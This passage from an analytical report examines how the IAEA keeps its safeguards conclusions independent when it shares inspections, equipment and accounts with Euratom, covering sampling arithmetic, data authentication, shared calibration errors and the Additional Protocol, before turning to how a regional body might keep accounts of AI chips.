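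Iraq's case shows how little a second measurement of declared material can reveal about a secret programme. Suppose a government outside Europe thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a European state is diverting declared material, and a 2 per cent chance that it is instead running a secret plant on undeclared uranium. If inspections that would catch nine diversions in ten find nothing, the combined probability falls from 4 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. Perfect measurements would lower it only to about 2 per cent, because they could not detect the plant. If the IAEA kept the imperfect inspections but added a search that would find a secret plant half the time, and neither found anything, the probability would fall to about 1.2 per cent.

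In such a case, the IAEA would do better to spend an extra day looking for undeclared plants than repeating Euratom's measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment took a similar view in 1995, saying that making sure there were no undeclared facilities was probably more important than small improvements to safeguards at declared ones.

However, the Office warned that if weak safeguards made it easy to divert declared material, states would be more tempted to do so. Iraq built a secret supply chain from Al Qaim to Tarmiya and, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, did not misuse the imported concentrate it had declared. Accounts of declared uranium cannot reveal secret plants, but they can deter a state from diverting that uranium. The state then has to find more elsewhere, and the mines, factories and purchases this requires give inspectors more to discover.

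The Office also described a possible bargain in which countries with large nuclear industries might give inspectors much freer access to their territory and receive fewer routine inspections in return. The technical argument for this is that a state would have to process stolen material further before using it in a bomb. The plutonium in spent reactor fuel is useless for a bomb until a reprocessing plant separates it. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant and no access to one abroad, it can worry less about a few missing fuel rods. The same reasoning applies to low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

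The bargain is much less safe for separated plutonium, which Europe's mixed-oxide fuel factories handled in quantity. A state could make weapon parts from it with little further processing, as Iraq hoped to do with its reactor fuel, so the absence of secret plants is less reassuring. Under the New Partnership Approach, safeguards were stricter at these factories than at power reactors. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, the plan at one factory was to replace continuous inspection with instruments and visits totalling four or five days a month. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves far less time between checks than Iraq had counted on. If the instruments could not give warning in time, Iraq's example would be a good reason to keep inspectors there.

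The Iraqi case can thus support both more independence for the IAEA and less routine work in Europe. The IAEA would need its own information about undeclared activity and its own timely checks on material close to weapons use, but it could spend fewer days watching Euratom inspect low-enriched uranium.

### Two reforms in the same months

The two reforms overlapped closely in time. The Board condemned Iraq in July 1991. That September, the IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa, which had just joined the treaty, had declared all its nuclear material. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, a committee also submitted a draft resolution on strengthening safeguards to the same session. The IAEA and Euratom set up their joint working group that month. The Board made its first decisions on special inspections and plant designs in February 1992, and Blix and the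 European commissioner signed the New Partnership Approach that April.

The available explanations for the reform in Europe do not cite Iraq as a cause or say that the IAEA needed inspectors for harder cases. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute the new approach to unnecessary duplication. *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* describes a joint review in 1991, which found that inspection in the European Union was far more intensive than elsewhere and wasted the IAEA's resources. The duplication was already years old by then, so the two bodies had reason enough to act without Iraq. Iraq may have made the waste harder to defend, but nobody involved seems to have said so at the time.

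One government, Switzerland, connected the two subjects before the agreement was signed. When the Board debated stronger safeguards after Iraq in February 1992, Switzerland proposed limiting their cost by relying more on regional systems such as Euratom and on national accounting systems. Blix asked in reply what price member states were willing to pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small. This exchange cannot explain why the working group began, because the group had started five months earlier. Four months after the debate, Blix told the Board that he would not delegate the IAEA's tasks.

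The connection became official policy only later. By 1995 the IAEA was using field trials under Programme 93+2 to test whether procedures developed with Euratom would work elsewhere. In December 1995 it sent every country with a comprehensive agreement a questionnaire about its accounting system, to find out where else it could share the work. By 1997 it had written the principles behind the European procedures into its general safeguards criteria. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) lists the New Partnership Approach as part of the strengthened system, under the heading of making optimal use of existing arrangements.

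## Whether a conclusion can be independent when the measurement is shared

Under the New Partnership Approach, one inspector can do a job and both inspectorates can use the result. Blix promised that the IAEA's conclusions would still be independent. That promise is worth little unless outsiders can tell whether the IAEA is keeping it.

### Five questions to ask of a measurement

A practical test is to ask who could make a result wrong without the IAEA noticing. For any measurement this comes down to five questions:

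- Who chooses what to measure, and when?
- Who controls the instrument, including its calibration?
- Who can alter the data before the IAEA sees them?
- Who decides what the data mean?
- Who can order a repeat?

The nationality or employer of the person taking the reading is not on this list. Suppose a Euratom inspector measures a container that the IAEA picked at random that morning, using an instrument that the IAEA has calibrated and sealed, and the reading goes to Vienna in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. The inspector has had little chance to influence the result. A measurement is independent only in name if an IAEA inspector reads the operator's own scale, with a container on it that the operator brought out.

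The IAEA does not need exclusive control on all five points, as long as anyone with a reason to hide a loss would leave a trace by interfering and the IAEA would find that trace. This costs less than having the IAEA do everything itself, but it is harder for outsiders to confirm, because they can count inspectors more easily than they can tell whether anyone looks for the traces.

### One inspection, step by step

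Suppose Euratom sends one of its own inspectors alone to the quarterly inspection of an ordinary power reactor, where cameras monitor the spent fuel.

The IAEA's own criteria determine what the visit has to achieve. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, explains that the IAEA and Euratom may each decide which activities they need to reach their own conclusions. Partnership Approach papers give the practical details for each type of plant, and officials of both bodies review and approve them.

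At the reactor, the inspector replaces a sealed camera unit with a fresh one. Someone who wanted to hide the removal of fuel could open the unit and replace the recording, though tamper-indicating seals are meant to reveal that. They could also hang the unopened unit in front of a different pond, which its location device would reveal. But in 1995, Thorstensen and Chitumbo reported that work on a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems was still under way, so the protection was incomplete when the IAEA and Euratom began trying out the arrangement.

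An unbroken seal is also weaker evidence than it looks. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a sealing system as the seal, the way it is attached and the enclosure around the material, and requires inspectors to examine all three. The IAEA can do this later for a camera unit, because the whole box comes back, but not for a storeroom. If Euratom's inspector sent the intact seal from a storeroom door to Vienna, the IAEA would know that nobody had opened the seal, but not whether someone had cut through the back wall.

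At the joint review in Luxembourg, IAEA staff see the images themselves and can interpret them independently. But two people watching the same screen may persuade each other to interpret the images the same way. It would take little effort to have each side write down its view before they discuss the images.

The IAEA's control is weakest when something has to be repeated. If a camera failed for six hours, nobody can film those hours again. According to the glossary, inspectors can finally settle such an anomaly only by verifying the material itself, so they would have to go back and check the fuel. The IAEA has the right to measure it, but an extra visit uses up inspection days under the agreed ceiling. Mildenstein, as might be expected of a Commission lawyer, also advises caution about applying "one job, one person" fully without Euratom's involvement, which she considers legally complex.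 Even so, the IAEA might have to argue about its legal position when it most wanted to send its own inspector.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo also mention quality control several times without describing it. How much it can achieve depends on how many results the IAEA repeats.

### How the IAEA authenticates shared equipment

Much of the evidence now leaves the plants as digital data. *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Commission and the IAEA have surveillance systems in all the larger civil nuclear facilities in the European Union. The joint networks are generally isolated from the operators' computers. At a growning number of sites, they send inspection data every day to servers in Luxembourg and Vienna. With its own copy in Vienna, the IAEA would be much more likely to notice if someone in Luxembourg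 later edited the record.

The IAEA still has to know that the data were genuine when they left the plant. It uses the term authentication for measures that assure it that information comes from a particular piece of equipment and has not been altered. For digital data, this usually means cryptography. Each camera uses a secret key, which is a long number, to compute a short code, or signature, from every image. If anyone changes the image, the signature no longer matches it.

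This method suits two inspectorates that share a camera. If they both checked images with the same secret password, either of them could also use it to forge an image. With a pair of keys, the secret key stays in the camera, and Euratom, the IAEA or anyone else can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, describes a camera system designed for such joint use, which relies on the IAEA's own infrastructure for managing keys. The IAEA planned to replace more than 1,200 older cameras with this system within four or five years. An undated IAEA page lists over 1,400 cameras worldwide, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

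Signatures are only one part of the protection. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the conditions under which the IAEA shares equipment with operators and with national or regional inspectorates. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel at the IAEA. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, after an analysis of how someone could defeat the equipment in that use. The equipment stays under the IAEA's seals or common seals, and the partner can access it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. If equipment falls short of these requirements, the two sides must agree on other measures to compensate.

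The IAEA designs these protections against a very capable opponent. Tolk and Zendel assume that the opponent has a state's resources and knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. This opponent can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can build an exact replacement for any housing damaged in a break-in. Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that partners often find the restrictions frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. They reply that such trust would often let partners change the equipment or the data, which would bring the IAEA's independence into question. Unless the Director General orders otherwise, the IAEA must treat the partner as a potential adversary.

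This sounds harsh when applied to Euratom, but it follows from Blix's rule against delegation. Even if the IAEA's own staff think Euratom is entirely honest, they still need the seals to convince governments that do not.

The timing of data sharing also matters. Suppose an operator has a batch of exactly 10 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's instrument reads 9.9 kg. If the operator sees that reading before making his declaration, he can declare 9.9 kg and keep 100 g, and the two figures will agree. Eighty such batches would yield 8 kg. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the IAEA to withhold its data until the operator has declared a figure. They also point out that a partner who receives the data knows when equipment has failed and could exploit the failure. Euratom receives the European data every day, so this risk remains even where the operator sees none of it.

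Inspectors sometimes use the operator's instruments because a modern plant may have no room for a second set. *Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* describes a device, developed jointly by Sandia and the European Commission, that copies the data leaving the operator's instrument, then authenticates and encrypts the copy for the inspectors. The device protects data only from the point where it is attached, so data falsified before that point, for example by tampering with the instrument, will still receive a valid signature.

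That limit applies to signatures in general. A signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but not whether the reading was right. The opponent Tolk and Zendel assume can place a radiation source or shielding near a sample so that an untouched instrument measures the wrong thing. Wrong readings from a badly calibrated instrument will also carry valid signatures.

Signatures on sensor data also do not authenticate the written accounts. According to Meylemans and colleagues, Euratom changes the format of some of the operators' data before passing them on. The IAEA could find it hard to tell whether a figure had been changed as well, and its inspectors would have to check the operator's original records.

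### How many containers to check

Inspectors can rarely measure everything, so they rely on samples. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty ten of them, which makes their records false. The inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

If the inspector checks *n* containers out of *N*, any one false container escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all *d* false containers escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of a miss that the inspector is willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives the formula in the IAEA's glossary:

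*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

With *N* = 200, *d* = 10 and *b* = 0.05, the tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, and 200 × (1 − 0.741) is about 51.8, so the inspector has to check 52 containers. The formula is a slightly cautious approximation, since the exact chance of missing all ten with 52 checks is about 4.5 per cent.

The calculation is the same whether the inspector works for Euratom or the IAEA, but it assumes the thief doesn't know in advance which containers the inspector will choose. A thief who knew all 52 would empty ten of the others, and the chance of detection would fall to zero. If he knew half of them, he could avoid those 26, and the chance of missing the theft would rise from 4.5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

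Thorstensen and Chitumbo list the preparation of sampling plans among Euratom's activities. A plan that sets only the number of containers to measure in each group doesn't reveal which ones will be measured, but a list of serial numbers that Euratom had a week in advance would be useless for detecting a theft in which Euratom was involved. The random selection has to happen shortly before the measurements, and the IAEA has to make it or be able to check that it was random.

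The date of an inspection raises the same problem, because neighbouring plants could lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA counters this at fuel factories by inspecting on random dates at short notice. The operator regularly submits data on the plant's activities to an electronic mailbox before knowing whether an inspector will come, so it cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit.

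In the European Union, Euratom has to take part in these inspections. According to Mildenstein, the IAEA gives it only 24 to 48 hours' notice, and Euratom keeps inspectors on standby because it would otherwise struggle to attend. A government that suspects Euratom's members of acting together would assume that the plant gets the same notice. This is a real weakness but a limited one, because a day might be enough to bring back borrowed fuel from a nearby factory, but not to turn plutonium metal back into fuel pellets.

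The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false container. If the instrument detected only half of them, the chance of missing the theft with 52 checks would rise to about one in four. A thief could make detection harder by taking 5 per cent, or 40 g, from every container in the store, which would still give him 8 kg. Every container would then be false, but a detector that only showed whether plutonium was present would find nothing wrong. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick tests to find empty containers and slower, more precise ones to find small shortfalls.

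By the same arithmetic, quality control is more likely to expose careless measurement than a theft Euratom is helping to hide. Suppose a Euratom inspector measures the 52 containers and the IAEA then remeasures ten of them, chosen at random. If the inspector was careless and got a third of the readings wrong, the IAEA would find at least one mistake about 98 per cent of the time. But if Euratom was helping to hide the theft, the IAEA could rely only on its own ten checks, which would find at least one of the ten empty containers among the 200 only about 41 per cent of the time.

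Repeating a small share of Euratom's work thus tests its competence well but its honesty fairly weakly. To be 95 per cent sure of catching a theft that Euratom was concealing, the IAEA would have to measure all 52 containers itself, which would eliminate the saving from sharing the work. A 41 per cent risk of exposure might still deter a government with much to lose, and the IAEA could raise that risk for plutonium by repeating more checks on it and fewer on low-enriched uranium.

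### An error that both inspectorates share

Euratom and the IAEA can honestly agree on a wrong figure if they use the same instrument. Suppose a plant's books show 400 kg of plutonium, but someone has removed 8 kg, leaving 392 kg. If the shared instrument reads about 2 per cent high, both inspectorates measure 400 kg (392 × 1.02 = 399.8). They then calculate the material unaccounted for as zero and miss the loss of a significant quantity.

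Taking more readings does not remove a systematic error, because the error is the same in every reading. Averaging reduces only random errors, which vary between readings and tend to cancel out. If the instrument also had a random error of 2 kg per reading, averaging 16 readings would reduce it to 0.5 kg. The smaller random error would make the inspectors more confident in the average, which would still be wrong at about 400 kg.

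Sharing also makes one of the IAEA's main tests ineffective. If a thief takes material and leaves the records unchanged, the IAEA's glossary gives only one way to detect the false records, which is for an inspector to measure the containers and compare the results with the operator's figures. If both figures come from the same instrument, the inspector is comparing a number with itself. The IAEA also uses past differences between operators' and inspectors' readings to estimate measurement errors. With a shared instrument, these differences would be misleadingly small, and the IAEA could overestimate the accuracy of its measurements.

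In the example, the 2 per cent error hides the loss only if it began after the book figure was set, or if that figure came from other instruments, such as a supplier's. An instrument that had always read 2 per cent high would have shown 408 kg when the plant held 400, and the later drop to 400 would have revealed the theft. An instrument is unlikely to drift by the right amount at the right time, so the greater danger is a person who can adjust the calibration when the plutonium is removed. Control of the calibration therefore matters more than ownership of the instrument.

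A separate standard, instrument or laboratory would each break the agreement between the two wrong readings, but they catch different faults.

| What the IAEA adds | What it would show in the example | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reference standard | A sample certified at 1.000 kg reads 1.020 kg | A wrong certificate, or an adjustment made after the test |
| Its own instrument | The plant holds about 392 kg | Small losses, if either instrument is imprecise |
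| Its own laboratory | The material contains less plutonium than the instrument indicates | A faulty scale, or a sample unlike the rest of the batch |

The second instrument has to be precise enough for the comparison to reveal a discrepancy. If both instruments have an error of 0.5 per cent, the error on the difference between them is about 2.8 kg, and an 8 kg discrepancy stands out clearly. If both have an error of 2 per cent, the error on the difference is about 11 kg, and an 8 kg discrepancy would be unremarkable. A cheap, imprecise second instrument might therefore appear to provide an independent check but add little.

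The amount of material in a container is its concentration multiplied by the weight. If a shared scale is faulty, the total will be wrong however precisely a laboratory measures the concentration. The IAEA would also need to check the scale with its own weights.

The IAEA has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and also uses a network of laboratories in its member states, which it must first qualify. Some of these also supply Seibersdorf with reference materials, so two separately managed laboratories can still depend on one standard. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also develops safeguards technologies, methods and standards that both Euratom and the IAEA use. This cooperation is sensible, and there is no sign that it has caused a shared error, but a flaw in one of those methods would affect both inspectorates.

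Occasionally checking results with a method based on a different physical principle would reduce this risk. For example, one technique measures plutonium by counting the electrons needed to change its chemical state, and another adds a known amount of a rare plutonium isotope to the sample and measures the proportions of the isotopes. A mistake in one would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in the other, so agreement between them is much better evidence than agreement between two laboratories using the same procedure.

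### What the IAEA can safely share

Staff are the easiest resource to share. A Euratom inspector can change a camera or take a reading for the IAEA if the IAEA chooses what to measure and can detect interference with the result. Sharing cameras is also reasonably safe, because sealed units with signed images give both inspectorates the same evidence, which neither can alter.

Sharing measuring instruments and laboratories requires more care, because signed data can still come from a wrongly calibrated instrument. The IAEA can share them and remain independent if it tests them with standards it controls and sometimes sends samples to other laboratories. Sharing the list of randomly selected containers in advance would defeat the purpose of selecting them at random. The IAEA also has to make the final judgement itself.

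Public documents show that the IAEA has rules of this kind. Its glossary requires every joint-use arrangement to cover any additional measures needed to keep the IAEA's activities and conclusions independent. It also bars the IAEA from basing conclusions on data from equipment with a compromised security component. The joint networks and newer cameras suggest that the two bodies have worked hard to meet these demanding standards. But this is evidence only about design, and the descriptions of the European equipment date from 2014 and come from the organisations that run it.

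More specific evidence of how well the arrangements work would include how many of Euratom's measurements the IAEA repeats each year, how often the results disagree and how often shared equipment fails authentication. None of these figures appears to be public. The IAEA's public statement for 2024 gives broad totals of more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Board of Governors receives the fuller Safeguards Implementation Report. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* records that the report for 2025 was on the Board's agenda in June 2026. Governments on the Board are therefore better placed than the public to judge, though Euratom's own members are among them.

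Tolk and Zendel warn that equipment is easier to defeat when others know exactly how it performs, so the IAEA has good reason to keep some technical details secret. This reason does not apply to the number of measurements it repeats. Under the sampling formula, the chance of detection is the same even if a thief knows that the inspector will check 52 containers, as long as he does not know which ones. The IAEA could therefore publish how many of Euratom's measurements it repeats, and how often the two results disagree, without making theft easier.

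## Who looks for undeclared nuclear activity in the European Union

After Iraq, the IAEA had to look for undeclared nuclear activity even in countries that a regional inspectorate already inspected. Euratom's founding treaty gives it a narrower job, so it could not simply take over the search.

### What Euratom can conclude

Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Because this test concerns declared uses, Euratom can conclude that a factory's uranium went into reactor fuel as declared, but not that the country has no other uranium.

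Euratom's inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people that deal with safeguarded material. This access depends on there being material to safeguard, so a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has never held uranium gives Euratom nothing to account for. Mildenstein writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that Euratom does not routinely use methods aimed at undeclared activities, such as environmental analysis, although her source for this dates from 1997.

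She sees a case for reading the treaty more broadly, since it gives Euratom the general task of preventing diversion and gives its inspectors wide access. But she finds it equally plausible that the treaty's drafters never designed Euratom as a non-proliferation body, and she leaves the question open.

### Declarations from Euratom and from governments

Euratom, the IAEA and the Union's thirteen non-nuclear-weapon states signed an Additional Protocol in 1998. It entered into force on 30 April 2004, after all the member states had ratified it. The European Union's *Additional Protocol* (1999) divides the new declarations between Euratom and the governments.

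| Who declares | What the IAEA receives |
|---|---|
| Euratom | Uranium mines and concentration plants; stocks of more than 10 tonnes of uranium too impure for full safeguards; material exempted from safeguards |
| Each government | Nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material; the manufacture of sensitive equipment; exports of listed equipment; ten-year plans for the nuclear industry |
| Both | Every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map; some waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is no longer under safeguards |

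For the most part, Euratom reports on nuclear material and governments report on activities that don't involve it. Governments fund much of the research and can require companies to report exports, so they are the obvious source for that information. Most declarations must be updated by 15 May each year, and governments report equipment exports every quarter.

The duty to report is weaker for private research. If a company researches enrichment without using nuclear material and without government money, authorisation or control, the government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA about it. A government that does not know about the work, or prefers not to know, will declare little.

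Governments report equipment exports only when the goods leave the Community, so they would not report a shipment of centrifuge parts from the Netherlands to Germany. According to Mildenstein, an annex therefore requires Euratom to tell the IAEA about transfers between member states. Some governments have also asked the Commission to handle other declarations for them. In her view, Euratom is still a mere "information broker" under the protocol, because it passes information on and takes no active part in the IAEA's checks. The Liaison Committee of the two inspectorates now includes the governments too.

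### Where the IAEA can go

The 1973 agreement limited IAEA inspectors to agreed strategic points during routine inspections. The European Union's protocol gives them access to any place on a nuclear site, as well as mines, decommissioned plants and other locations that governments have declared. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons. While inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

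The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples do not settle the matter. A government that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for example at a neighbouring location. The IAEA does not yet have an ordinary right to sample across a wide area, because its Board must first approve the method.

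The protocol forbids the IAEA from checking all the declarations mechanically or systematically. Inspectors can visit nuclear sites selectively without first finding anything suspicious. They need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before they can visit a declared workshop outside those sites or an undeclared location. They usually have to give the government a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

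Euratom has a smaller part in these visits than in routine inspections. When the IAEA visits a nuclear site, it notifies both the government and Euratom, whose inspectors may attend as long as they do not delay the visit. When it visits a declared workshop outside any nuclear site, it has to notify only the government, and Euratom has no right to attend. Euratom can still reject any official the IAEA proposes as an inspector, provided it does so within three months of the proposal.

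In one member state, IAEA inspectors used this access to find nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. According to Mildenstein, the accounts had listed it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site and badly stored. The IAEA took no enforcement measures against the country, but the Commission issued a formal warning in June 2021 based on the IAEA's information.

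Mildenstein treats the case as an example of two complementary systems, which is fair, since the IAEA had found the material and the Commission had legal power over the company. She also argues that this was not a diversion. The accounts were still wrong, and the IAEA discovered this by looking where the records showed nothing to measure.

### How the IAEA evaluates a whole country

A state evaluation group, made up of specialists from the IAEA's safeguards department, compares everything the IAEA knows about a country and looks for inconsistencies. The information includes the accounts, the protocol declarations, the results of inspections and environmental samples, satellite images, published sources and information from third parties.

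Suppose a country outside the Union reports that it has sold special vacuum pumps to a European engineering firm. The European government's declarations mention no enrichment work, and Euratom's accounts show no uranium at the firm. A satellite image shows a new building with an unusually large electricity supply. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they could point to undeclared enrichment. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the sale, and the government must do so within 60 days if the pumps are on the protocol's list. If the answers do not make sense, inspectors can ask to take samples at the firm, where even a few particles of enriched uranium would be hard to explain.

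The group also works out how the country could obtain a bomb's worth of material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes this acquisition path analysis. The country might, for example, steal spent fuel from a reactor, reprocess it in a secret plant and produce plutonium metal. The IAEA sorts the paths by how long it estimates each would take: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. It sets higher detection goals for short paths and for those that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium.

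The group then sets a target for detecting each step and chooses inspections and other checks to meet it. Staff in Vienna also search for signs of secret plants and periodically reassess the country's ability to build them. Several levels of management and a committee review the resulting plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

### The broader conclusion and fewer inspections

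If the evaluation raises no concerns, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) bases this conclusion on finding no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared plants, or undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. Without an Additional Protocol, a country can get only the narrower conclusion that its declared material remained in peaceful activities.

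For 2023, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 74 countries, including 25 of the Union's 26 non-nuclear-weapon states. The exception was Cyprus, which the IAEA had not finished evaluating but was not accusing of wrongdoing. Cyprus had an old version of a simplified agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material, and updated it between July 2024 and June 2025. France, as a nuclear-weapon state, gets a separate conclusion that covers only material in selected plants.

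The number for the Union has probably changed little since. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries, with Morocco the only new one. The European Union's statement to the Board in June 2026 gives the same total for 2025.

The conclusion also affects how much the IAEA inspects. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) explains that with greater assurance about undeclared activities, the intensity of inspections at declared plants "can be reduced". In the statement for 2023, the IAEA wrote more cautiously that it "optimized" the frequency and intensity of these inspections. It calls the resulting mix of measures integrated safeguards and applied them in all 25 of those Union countries in 2023.

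A simple calculation shows why confidence about secret plants can justify fewer inspections. Suppose the IAEA wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting the path that begins with stolen spent fuel. Let *p* be the chance of noticing the theft and *q* the chance of finding the secret reprocessing plant. If the two chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one step is:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

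If the IAEA could not find the plant, *q* would be zero and inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft. If it had an 80 per cent chance of finding the plant, a 50 per cent chance of detecting the theft would be enough, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The IAEA could then visit the reactor less often.

For separated plutonium, the search for undeclared activity barely reduces the inspection needed. A thief would need only a small workshop to turn the plutonium into weapon parts, and the IAEA might have a 10 per cent chance of finding the workshop. Inspections would then have to catch the theft about 89 per cent of the time.

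The danger is that the IAEA overestimates *q*. If it believed it would find a secret reprocessing plant 80 per cent of the time but the true figure was 30 per cent, its chance of detecting the path would be 65 per cent, not the 90 per cent it expected. The IAEA has few known cases of secret plants on which to test its search, whereas it can test its instruments against known samples.

According to Mildenstein, integrated safeguards have reduced routine visits in the Union, such as the quarterly inspections of power reactors. The IAEA uses more random inspections instead. Euratom counted 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, including some of its own. IAEA inspectors carried out some of the unannounced ones alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. They are now much more independent than when they mostly watched Euratom's inspectors work.

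### Where the IAEA still depends on Euratom

The IAEA now reaches its own conclusion about whether EU states have declared all their nuclear material and activities, a question outside Euratom's mandate. It gets much of its information directly from governments and visits places where Euratom has no role. A government outside Europe that fears a secret plant in Germany has no reason to think that Euratom has looked for one, but the IAEA's conclusion is worth taking seriously.

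But the broader conclusion also covers declared material, and for that the IAEA still relies on accounts that Euratom collects and checks. A good search for secret plants cannot make up for gaps in what the IAEA knows about declared stocks. According to the European Union's statement, the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, which is outside the Union, for 2025 because wartime conditions prevented it from verifying some declared material, although it had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

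The old dispute about shared measurement therefore remains, above all for separated plutonium.

Evaluating one country at a time is also poorly suited to addressing the oldest fear about Euratom, that its members might act together. The IAEA's path analysis estimates what a single state could do. If one member supplied spent fuel and another secretly reprocessed it, neither country's own path might look short. The IAEA would have to connect the two countries' activities, and its information on shipments between them would come mainly from Euratom. The IAEA's groups can presumably compare their findings, but a government that suspects collusion would want to know that they do.

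Mildenstein sees a related legal problem in the IAEA's state-level approach, which deals with each country more or less bilaterally even though the Union's members have transferred their powers over safeguards to the Community. She thinks the state-level approach can coexist with the New Partnership Approach, though the two inspectorates may have to revise some of their arrangements.

The quality of Euratom's accounts depends on what operators have to report. A new safeguards regulation, adopted on 26 May 2025 and in force since 6 July 2025, replaces the one from 2005. It covers more of the people who handle nuclear material, including operators of disposal and decommissioning facilities. They must describe their installations and report their stocks and flows. The regulation also promotes digital reporting and adjusts reporting requirements to the material's strategic value.

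The 1973 agreement and the Additional Protocol set Euratom's obligations to the IAEA, and the regulation does not change them. It should indirectly improve the accounts the IAEA receives by improving operators' reports. Its wider coverage of waste and old plants looks useful after the case that led to the 2021 warning, where the accounts no longer showed material that was still on the site. But that operator already had to keep accounts and kept them badly, so someone still needs to check for material that operators fail to report.

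### Objections to the IAEA's judgement

Some governments worried that the state-level approach would let the IAEA treat countries unequally. Under the older criteria, a government could check that similar reactors in Belgium and Japan received the same number of visits. Under the new approach, the number of visits also depends on an assessment of the whole country, and the inspection plan is an internal IAEA document. A government that receives more inspections than its neighbour cannot easily find out whether the reason is technical or political.

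The IAEA answers that it assesses every country by the same method. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen countries, including the United States and Russia, helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times. It discusses the practical measures with the national or regional authority, and its plan for a country cannot give it rights beyond those in that country's agreements. By June 2025 it had applied the revised method to 45 countries. Almost all of them could expect no increase in inspections and other field visits, and the IAEA found the results consistent and reproducible.

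These are good protections against arbitrary treatment, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the IAEA. Even the European Union, which supports the approach, told the Board in 2026 that it looked forward to more information. The IAEA has a better reason for secrecy here than for withholding how many of Euratom's measurements it repeats, because publishing its detection targets for each path would show a government which path the agency watched least. The IAEA could still publish more worked examples for imaginary countries.

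Critics can also object that the IAEA depends on intelligence from its members, who may withhold it, as several did in Iraq's case. The problem could be worse in Europe, because many of the intelligence services best placed to notice a secret plant in Germany or Belgium belong to those countries' allies, who might prefer to deal with it privately. Even if the IAEA were fully independent of Euratom, it might not receive the intelligence it needed to find the plant.

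The protocol gives some protection against false accusations. The IAEA has to put its reasons for a visit in writing, and it may not draw conclusions about an inconsistency until the government has had a chance to explain. It can also compare a tip with trade reports, satellite images and its own samples.

These rules help much less when nobody sends a tip. The IAEA would then need a clue from the trade reports, the images or the published sources to find a plant hidden away from any nuclear site.

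## What this implies for a regional account of AI chips

No regional body keeps accounts of AI chips, and no global verifier exists to receive them. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed tracking them because inspectors would need something physical to check under an international limit on dangerous AI development, and several of these researchers take the IAEA as a model. If governments agreed on such a limit, a group of states might offer to keep and check the chip records for its own territory, as Euratom does for nuclear material. The global verifier would then have to decide how far to rely on the group's records and checks.

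The nearest proposal is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that chip manufacturers report their production and sales to a worldwide registry, and suggests that regional coalitions, for example in South-East Asia, could coordinate inspections and verify local reporting. Such a coalition would sit between the companies and the global body, as Euratom does. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends that Europe develop tools for tracking hardware and offer them to the world as an international broker. Europe would still need someone else to check its own chips if it took on that role.

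The European Union's AI Act already regulates one use of chips by putting extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^25 operations. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that European, American and British policy all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and had no independent technical way to check them.

### What a chip account would contain

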